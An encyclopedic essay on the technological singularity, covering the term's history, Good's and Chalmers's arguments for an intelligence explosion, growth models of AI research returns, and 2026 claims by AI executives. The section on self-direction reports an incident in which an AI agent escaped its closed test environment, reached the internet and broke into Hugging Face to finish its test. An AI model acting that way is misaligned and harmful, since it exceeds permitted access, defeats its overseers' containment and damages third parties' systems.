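# The technological singularity and human agency

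## What people mean by the technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition after which machine intelligence far above the human level drives events. In the usual account, people build machines that can design better machines, the improvements come faster and faster, and humans soon no longer understand or direct what is happening. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s. For most of that time it was discussed mainly by science fiction writers and a small circle of futurists, but in 2026 the heads of several large AI companies began to say that the singularity had started. They do not all mean the same thing by the word, and neither did the people who coined and spread it.

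### The history of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks to zero, and has no value at zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations stop giving sensible answers. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to human history in 1958, in a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted this remark, which does not mention intelligent machines, and thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

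Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, had used the word in a short 1983 opinion piece. His 1993 paper, written for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, gave the singularity a definite cause, which was the creation through technology of entities more intelligent than people. He saw four ways this might happen. Computers might "wake up" and exceed human intelligence. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user would count as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. In all but the first, people are part of the superhuman intelligence, so the singularity was not originally only a story about machines replacing people.

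Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered the superhuman mind essential, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Once such a mind was driving progress, progress would speed up, become impossible to foresee, and probably include the creation of still greater minds. He reported that science fiction writers already felt this unpredictability as an "opaque wall" across the future that their most careful extrapolations could not get past.

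The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized his own version of the singularity in his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*. He based it on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so capability grows exponentially, and when one technology reaches its limits another takes over. Because this growth follows a smooth curve, Kurzweil could put dates on his predictions, with human-level AI arriving around 2029 and humans merging with computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The merger sets his version apart, since Vinge had treated it as one possible route to the singularity and Kurzweil made it the end point. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes the merger as an escape from the limits of body and brain through nanotechnology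 and brain-computer interfaces.

### Three schools and three senses

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people mashed these ideas together into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can say with fair precision when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
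| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will differ in kind from the past | Nobody can predict a smarter mind without being as smart, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, and intelligence shoots up until it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

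(Good was the British statistician who first set out the argument for an intelligence explosion, in 1965.)

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict what computers will be like in 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives well before then, the strong event-horizon claim implies that such a forecast is impossible. The strong intelligence-explosion claim implies that the forecast greatly underestimates progress, because minds running at the speed of transistors would by then be doing the research. Someone who accepts Kurzweil's version of the singularity may therefore have to reject Vinge's.

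The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished a loose sense of the term, in which ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. To illustrate the strict sense, suppose that AI systems of human ability design computer processors and need two years of their own working time to double processor speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each generation were also somewhat more intelligent than the last, intelligence too would pass every finite level by that date. This is physically impossible because energy is finite, and Chalmers did not expect it. He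 reserved the word for a third, core sense, an intelligence explosion in which machines design more capable machines, whether or not they also get faster or anything becomes infinite. The outcome would be superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains.

Whether "mathematics went through a singularity in October 2026" is true depends on which sense of the word is meant. That month OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted online 722 papers that an unreleased AI model had generated on more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs. The claim is at least defensible in Chalmers's loose sense. It is false in his core sense, because proving theorems does not amount to designing a better model. In the strict sense, it could not be true of anything.

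### Improving oneself and directing oneself

Discussions of a singularity often conflate self-improvement with self-direction, though a machine can have one without the other. A self-improving machine becomes more capable through its own activity, while a self-directed machine chooses its goals or steps without a person specifying them.

AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, had the first ability and almost none of the second. It started with the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and had no human games to study. It played against itself millions of times, adjusting its neural network towards the play that won, until it could beat the strongest existing programs. AlphaZero could not change its goal of winning, which people had set, and it did not alter the learning procedure that DeepMind's engineers had written. It therefore fell well short of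 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved ones are better at making the next improvement. An intelligence explosion depends on this process.

An incident in July 2026 shows the reverse case. During a security test, an AI agent (a system that chooses its own actions as it pursues a goal over many steps) running on two OpenAI models got out of its closed test environment and reached the internet. It then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for material that would help it complete the test. Choosing those steps required no change to the models. OpenAI described the attack as self-directed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the AI had not set its own goals and that the models were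 still working on a task people had assigned. The two accounts are compatible because OpenAI was describing how the agent chose its steps, while Jackson was describing where its goal came from.

An intelligence explosion could therefore, in principle, stay directed throughout at an aim that people had chosen. Whether they could still change that aim partway through is a separate question about human agency.

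### Human agency

Human agency is people's capacity to form aims, choose among real options, act on them and correct the result. The psychologist Albert Bandura divided agency into four parts: intention, forethought, self-regulation and reflection. Someone who decides to leave her job and open a bakery has an intention. She uses forethought when she works out what the ovens and rent will cost, and self-regulation when she keeps to her savings plan and makes up for the months when she saved too little. A year later, she may reflect on whether the plan was sound or whether she still wants a bakery.

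Institutions have a similar kind of agency, but it is spread over many people. To clean up its river, a city needs a council to adopt the aim, engineers to estimate what will work, inspectors to check discharges, and voters or courts who can reverse the policy if it fails.

A person can have some of these parts of agency without the others. A patient who follows a computer's advice about her treatment, but cannot follow its reasoning, still intends to get well and can refuse the advice. But she has no good way of telling whether refusing would be wise. A technology can therefore weaken people's agency while leaving them formally in charge, and we cannot detect this by counting who signs the decisions.

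### Four claims about obsolescence

When someone says that AI will make humans obsolete, the sentence can express any of four claims, and none of them entails the next.

The performance claim is that machines will do better than people at particular tasks. This has long been true in chess, where no human player can beat the best programs. Yet professional chess players still earn a living, because audiences want to watch people play. So the performance claim can be true without the redundancy claim, which is that human work will no longer be needed or worth paying for. Redundancy did happen to the clerks who did arithmetic by hand for observatories, which no longer hire them.

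Those clerks lost an occupation and kept their votes. On a larger scale, a population that lived on the income from automated factories might have no jobs at all and still own the factories and make the laws. The power claim, that people will no longer decide what happens, needs something more. It would be true of a country in which automated systems ran the army, the courts and the budget, and the citizens had no way to overrule them or switch them off. (One may well suspect that people without economic value would not keep their power for long. That is a prediction about politics, and it needs its own evidence.)

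The worth claim is that people matter less because they are less intelligent than machines. For example, someone would be making this claim if they argued that a data centre should get electricity before a hospital during a shortage because it housed the better minds. The claim does not follow from people losing power either, since small children decide very little and hardly anyone concludes that they matter less.

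Some people hold some of these claims without the others. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in November 2026 that AI might soon outperform the best humans by a wide margin in nearly every field. In the same post, reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he rejected a "handover" of society to AI and asked for technology that gives people more agency. He accepts the performance claim as a forecast but treats the power claim as a danger the industry has to avert.

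### Announcements that the singularity has begun

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of 10 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing returns. The phrase suggests Vinge's school, but the post is closer to accelerating change. Altman found the approach to superintelligence much less weird than one might have expected, and thought that wonders would keep becoming routine. He was careful about the intelligence explosion, calling researchers' use of existing AI tools to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishing it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided.

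Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, Tesla and SpaceX, followed in January 2026 with "we have entered the singularity". According to the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026), he explained on the podcast *Moonshots* that AI is growing exponentially as algorithms, chips and data improve, that it will surpass human intelligence, and that there is no way back. This combines Kurzweil's exponential growth with Vinge's threshold. On 31 January, however, Musk wrote on X of "the very early stages of the singularity". Fortune (2026) reported that he was reacting to a discussion of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages. Since a point of no return does not have early stages, he seems by then to have meant a period of change.

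Altman's second declaration came on a podcast in late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. ABC News took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, which would be the core sense. Quiroz-Gutierrez drew on the 2025 post and took the remark to describe a gradual change that begins while people remain in control and daily life still looks normal. The words the two outlets quote fit either reading, though the earlier post favours the gradual one. Musk repeated his own claim within days and added that AI was "already superhuman at many things", which is a claim about performance on some tasks. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) includes both quotations. It also reports that in August people still selected the research goals and validated the results, and that no company had reached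 full recursive self-improvement, which counts against a singularity in the core sense.

Other executives used the term differently. Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January 2026, while conceding that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence was commercial. Kahn reports that new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year and that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe had more than doubled. This is accelerating change, which does not require machines to surpass people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. He cited Vinge for the idea that AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace, although Vinge had insisted that speed without superhuman minds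 would not qualify. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only "in the foothills" of the singularity.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that, as far as he knew, none of the people declaring the singularity had defined the word. After Altman's July remark, he went through the possible definitions in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He wrote that technology has not escaped control, because people can still switch the systems off, and that people have not merged with computers. He also listed ten achievements that he thought an AI equal to the best humans should manage, and counted no more than two that had been met. Two authors at the University of Sydney also answered Altman, saying that a singularity requires both repeated self-improvement and intelligence above the human level. They called this the term's precise meaning, but the term's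 history does not support that claim. These tests apply to the demanding senses of the word, but not to the Collisons' claim, which requires much less.

Musk went further on 22 November 2026, declaring, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." This is the singularity in Vinge's sense, a mind beyond the human. Musk was responding to an announcement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Common Dreams called the result unverified, while VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described the proof as machine-verified. Even a correct proof would show superhuman performance in only one field, while superintelligence requires it in nearly all. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made roughly this point in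 reply, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He said that cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere without human help, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. VentureBeat concluded that AI had crossed a threshold but that a post-human singularity had not arrived, because human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the machines' results.

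## The argument that machines could improve themselves far beyond people

### Good's argument

The original argument for an intelligence explosion, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), is only a few sentences long. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people, and could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

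The claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design one "better than itself" depends on an unstated step, which Chalmers supplied. People built the first such machine, so it is among the machines people can design. A better designer than people can design a machine better than any of those, including the first ultraintelligent machine. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, with the first one in place of the human designers.

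Good's argument doesn't specify how large each improvement must be. If each machine improved on its maker by a tenth as much as its maker had improved on the one before, every step of his reasoning would still hold, but the machines' abilities would level off barely above where they started. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) singles out Good's word "unquestionably" for this reason. An intelligence explosion may not follow if discoveries become harder to make, or if research runs short of something that intelligence cannot supply.

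Good's remark about the last invention applied only if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before this condition, as does *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016). The omission is unfortunate because the condition is the only part of the argument in which people stay in charge, and they do so by taking the machine's advice. Being good at designing machines does not make a machine docile, so the argument needs a separate reason to expect docility. Good still wanted the machine built soon, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on it.

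### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers set out the argument as a series of premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. By AI he meant a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and by AI+ a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI before long, the extension premise is that AI will lead to AI+ soon after, and the amplification premise is that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a much more cautious timeline than most singularity writers give.

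He defended equivalence by arguing that the brain is a machine whose workings engineers could eventually copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to produce it too. Some of the strongest critics of the singularity do not dispute this premise. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. Walsh, a computer scientist, thought in 2016 that superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away, but still doubted there would be a singularity.

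Extension depends on how people build the first AI. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot produce geniuses just by doing it better. Copying a brain into software has the same limitation, since a more faithful copy is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers thought machine learning was different because people could go on to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh objected that such improvements had been slow and difficult, and that a system does not get better at learning by learning to recognize speech. To assume otherwise, he argued, confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. But the extension premise relies on people to make the improvements, so his second point applies instead to amplification, where the machines have to make them.

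Amplification depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He said this was perhaps the most promising point for an opponent to attack. If a 10% gain in intelligence allowed only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines would be only about 21% more intelligent than at the start, even after infinitely many generations.

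Chalmers replied that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. He suggested that Alan Turing differed only a little from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show whether returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. He also objects that Chalmers moves from a claim about intelligence to one about design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and his success might equally show that his design ability was far above average.

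The criticism is fair, but Chalmers doesn't need the full thesis. He points out that it could still lead to superintelligence if it held for only one kind of system, and for a hundred generations rather than forever. However, a hundred generations is a long way to extrapolate from Turing.

The conclusion also holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. War, an energy shortage, a ban or a general reluctance to continue would each be a defeater. Chalmers thought motives were more likely than circumstances to stop an explosion. Human agency matters here because people could decide not to build AI+. When he asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point about this, they agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

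The machines could be reluctant too, if they judged that creating successors was against their own interests. *AI will not want to self improve* (2026) argues that this possibility makes self-improvement substantially less likely than standard accounts suggest. Those accounts assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The paper's argument is strongest for machines that choose their own goals, because a company that assigns its models to AI research needs only their compliance.

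### A growth model

The proportionality thesis is vague about what counts as proportionate. Economists have a more exact way to ask the question, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the capability of AI systems, R the research effort that goes into improving them, and g the proportional growth rate of A. Then

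g = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. It is below 1 if they get in one another's way or duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly progress gets harder as capability rises. When β is 1, each doubling of capability halves the growth that a given research effort produces.

While people do the research, R depends on how many of them the laboratories hire. Once machines do all of it, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers. The growth rate then varies as A^(λ−β), so each improvement brings the next one sooner if λ is larger than β and delays it if λ is smaller. The outcome therefore depends on whether the ratio r = λ/β is above or below 1. This ratio, called the returns to research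 effort, is the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

The table works this through for β = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 |
| Fourth | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Ten doublings together (about a thousandfold) | 70 | 120 | 242 |
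| All further doublings | finished by about month 93 | never finished | never finished |

In the first column, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into less than eight years. This is hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a definite date. The middle column shows exponential growth. In the last column, growth continues but keeps slowing. Chalmers's speed example, in which each design cycle takes half as long as the last, is the special case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so improvements never get harder to find.

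(The value of r settles only the direction. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is again 1.2, but the doublings shorten more gently and the series takes 179 months.)

Even in the slowing column, capability grows a thousandfold in about 20 years, so Good's conclusion that machines would leave people far behind does not strictly require an explosion. The time people would have to notice what was happening and respond depends on r.

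### Whether ideas get harder to find

Most economists who study research think that β is above zero. Thorstad compares discovery to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and the later ones take days or weeks to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs, but in the 2000s it yielded less than one. Thorstad's main example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study of several industries by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen. The industry kept up the pace only by using far more labour and capital. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so artificial researchers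 would face it too.

Improvements would get harder to find, but each success would also increase the number of artificial researchers. Total progress can then speed up even while each researcher achieves less and less, as in the column for r = 1.2, where a given effort loses half its effect with every doubling. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include declining research productivity.

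His chip example even suggests a high r. A doubling every two years for 43 years makes about 21 doublings, and an eighteenfold increase in effort is slightly more than four doublings, so r is about 5. Chips that designed themselves would not necessarily improve explosively, because a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as good at semiconductor research, and someone would still have to build the factories. But ideas in that industry got much harder to find while r stayed well above 1, so evidence of the first kind cannot by itself rule out an explosion.

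Other fields look less favourable. Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it tried to reproduce this estimate. For software, Epoch's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how many tests they run and how much each change improves its play. Epoch converted the improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts the threshold of 1 only slightly more than one standard error away.

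Epoch also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The middle estimate of r was above 1 in all four cases, but never by a statistically significant amount. Each estimate relies on a single average growth rate for the software and uses the number of publishing authors as a rough measure of research effort. Epoch considered it very plausible that r for software exceeds 1, but did not think the data were strong evidence for a singularity driven by software alone.

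Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more confident. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) supposes that AI can do all the work of AI researchers while the stock of computers stays fixed. It estimates that the computing needed for a given level of language model performance had been halving about every six months. Because efficiency was probably growing faster than the research effort behind it, the report concludes that automated research would accelerate. A sequel, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. The sequel describes these figures as guesses. They reflect an assumption in Forethought's model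 that returns to research decline as software approaches its maximum possible efficiency.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without estimating r. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows equals "optimization power" (the design effort applied) divided by "recalcitrance" (the effort each unit of improvement takes). If the machine supplies the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows even faster. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

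Thorstad accepts several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance but denies that they are enough. Engineers could probably make quick improvements to the first software copy of a human brain. A machine could also read the whole Library of Congress, or run on better hardware. These are all believable ways to improve a machine, but none shows that the improvements would continue. Thorstad notes that humanity as a whole already has the Library of Congress, and that it has improved our abilities only to a limited extent. This criticism of Bostrom's evidence succeeds, but recalcitrance could still be low for some other reason.

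### Shortages that cleverness cannot fix

In the model, research effort consists entirely of thinking. Real AI research also needs experiments, which use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into the final training of its models. If a laboratory had a million artificial researchers but no more chips than before, the researchers might have to wait a very long time to run their experiments.

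In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated how much this could matter. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort and researchers for one-third, doubling the researchers on a fixed stock of chips raises research effort by only 26%. The feedback is then a third as strong as in the simple model, so r would have to exceed 3 instead of 1. Using growth rates from an AI laboratory, Ho and Whitfill found that this correction lowers the effective returns to below 1.

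The argument depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Forethought argues that it partly can, because better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power that experiments need. A laboratory short of chips might also choose its experiments more carefully. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how easily AI laboratories can use researchers in place of computing power was inconclusive.

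Experiments and training also take time. In the r = 1.2 column, the eleventh doubling would take three months. If training a new model took three months, the acceleration would stop at about that point unless training runs got shorter. Forethought expects them to get shorter, for the same reason as before.

Thorstad argues more generally that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to the parts of AI training. AI might make rapid progress on the parts where it is easy to check whether a change has helped, and hardly any on the others. They call the result a growth spurt, which would end once the slow parts made up most of the cost. It would also end if the fast parts reached a ceiling. For example, code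 that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help to pick apples and take the low-hanging fruit.

Physical limits are further away, but they certainly exist. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Any hyperbolic growth must therefore slow eventually, but this tells us little about whether it would slow before or after machines had far surpassed people. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the upper limit of intelligence, and Walsh agrees that there is no reason to think people are near it.

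More capable AI earns more revenue, and enough revenue could ease some shortages by paying for more chips and experiments. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add this economic feedback to the feedback within research. In their simulation, full automation of software research together with 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research from the start, however, so it doesn't predict whether or when that will happen.

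### The strength of the feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration if the numbers of people and chips stopped growing. The answer depends on a loop in which more research effort makes software more efficient, which makes AI more capable, which in turn adds to research effort. The strengths of these three links multiply, and the acceleration sustains itself if their product is greater than 1.

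They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes r, the strength of the first link, equal to 1. For the second link, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and find that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

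Least is known about the third link, from capability back to research. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. They conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback appeared to be getting stronger.

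Their conclusion is a reasonable best guess, but it would not take much to overturn it. The 9% is an average. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, accounting for half of the fourfold gain, it would have grown 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The value of r is also less certain than the calculation suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of growth in software efficiency from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. With a tripling of effort, these would give values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1. The threshold would be about 7% per point at the top of that range, which is below the observed 9%, and about 42% at the bottom.

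The economists Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *Economics of recursive self improvement*, describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they considered.

The speed of AI progress is a poor guide to how strongly AI's improvements feed back into further improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one other. An AI system's reproduction number is the strength of this feedback relative to the rate at which research gets harder. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips every year, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up. It also need not pass 1 at any particular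 level of capability, which supports Walsh's complaint that singularity writers treat human intelligence as a tipping point without saying why.

### From research skill to other abilities

If the feedback does become strong enough, skill at AI research would explode first, and other abilities might not follow. Chalmers addressed this problem by restating his argument in terms of two capacities, one that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another that people care about, such as the ability to do science. The second explodes only if large enough gains in the first always bring some gain in the second. Chalmers thought this link was more plausible for science than for happiness. His restated argument also avoids the assumption, which some critics reject, that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence.

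Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. AI might then solve old problems in mathematics and produce new materials while messier work hardly changed. The acceleration could still spread to broad capabilities, for instance if the narrow systems discovered a way for AI to learn from very few examples.

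Walsh's best-known objection also concerns the step from one ability to another. Singularity writers often stress that electronic circuits are far faster than neurons. Walsh replies, adapting an idea of Vinge's, that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to the claim that speed alone produces superintelligence, but a much weaker one to Good's argument, in which the machine is already a better designer than any person before the intelligence explosion begins. A machine that could do research a thousand times faster than a person would do a thousand years' worth of thinking in one year, although its experiments might not speed up as much.

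Walsh also argues that later improvements may shrink. If each gain in intelligence is half as large as the one before, a machine can improve itself for ever without becoming more than twice as intelligent. Chalmers's speed example uses the same arithmetic, but it shrinks the time between gains instead of their size. Both calculations are correct, and only evidence about research can show which is closer to how AI would improve.

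Walsh's last objection comes from the theory of computation. Some problems become harder so quickly as they get larger that even exponential improvements in computing barely help, and no computer can solve others at all. But people cannot solve those problems either, so these limits do not prevent a machine from doing far better than people at everything else. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied to Walsh's objections one by one in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He reached broadly similar conclusions but considered a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

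Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds hard to believe. He also cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling.

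Whether growth looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence likewise becomes linear if intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale does not affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. That depends on how much more research a better machine gets done, which chess ratings and transistor counts do not measure.

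### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil argues from history rather than from a mechanism within AI research. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he lists milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer and plots how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. With both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line sloping down towards the present, as if major events were arriving faster and faster.

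Kurzweil's chart is weak evidence that change is accelerating, because someone has to choose the milestones. If a historian picks one event from about ten thousand years ago, one from a thousand, one from a hundred and one from ten, the gaps between them will shrink by a factor of ten each time, whatever happened in those years. A historian who did the same in 1726 would have found the gaps shrinking toward 1726. People also remember the recent past in more detail, so even an honest list is likely to have this shape.

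His curves for computing are much better, because they count things like calculations per second, which nobody has to select. But they show exponential growth, and an exponential curve has no singularity. Walsh compares the function 2^t, which is finite at every moment, with the hyperbolic function 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold every 20 years, and no point on its curve is more special than any other. To get a date from such a curve, a forecaster has to decide how much computing power would count as a singularity. The intervals between milestones do shrink in the way that hyperbolic growth would require, so that curve would supply a date, but its data were selected.

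Even a hyperbolic curve that fits good data can fail as a forecast. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad notes that a well-known model published in 1960 fitted such growth with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. He cites a projection that the population will instead level off at about 11 billion by 2100. The curve reflected a real feedback, since more people had more children. That feedback weakened because people began to have smaller families, a change no one could have predicted from the earlier figures.

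### What the arguments can settle

Good's reasoning leads to an explosion if each improvement is large enough. The growth model gives the required size, but neither it nor Good's reasoning shows how large the improvements would actually be. Thorstad thinks that those who predict an explosion bear the burden of proof, because such growth would be extraordinary, and he would give the hypothesis a low probability until they meet it. That seems right for Bostrom's 18 months. It is harder to apply to the claim that r for AI software exceeds 1, since the published estimates fall on both sides of 1 and neither side is obviously the extraordinary one.

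AI companies hold most of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Companies could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare their progress, which would show how far researchers can make up for a shortage of it. If that costs too much, a company could ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

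## AI as a tool, and the dispute over whether it can stay one

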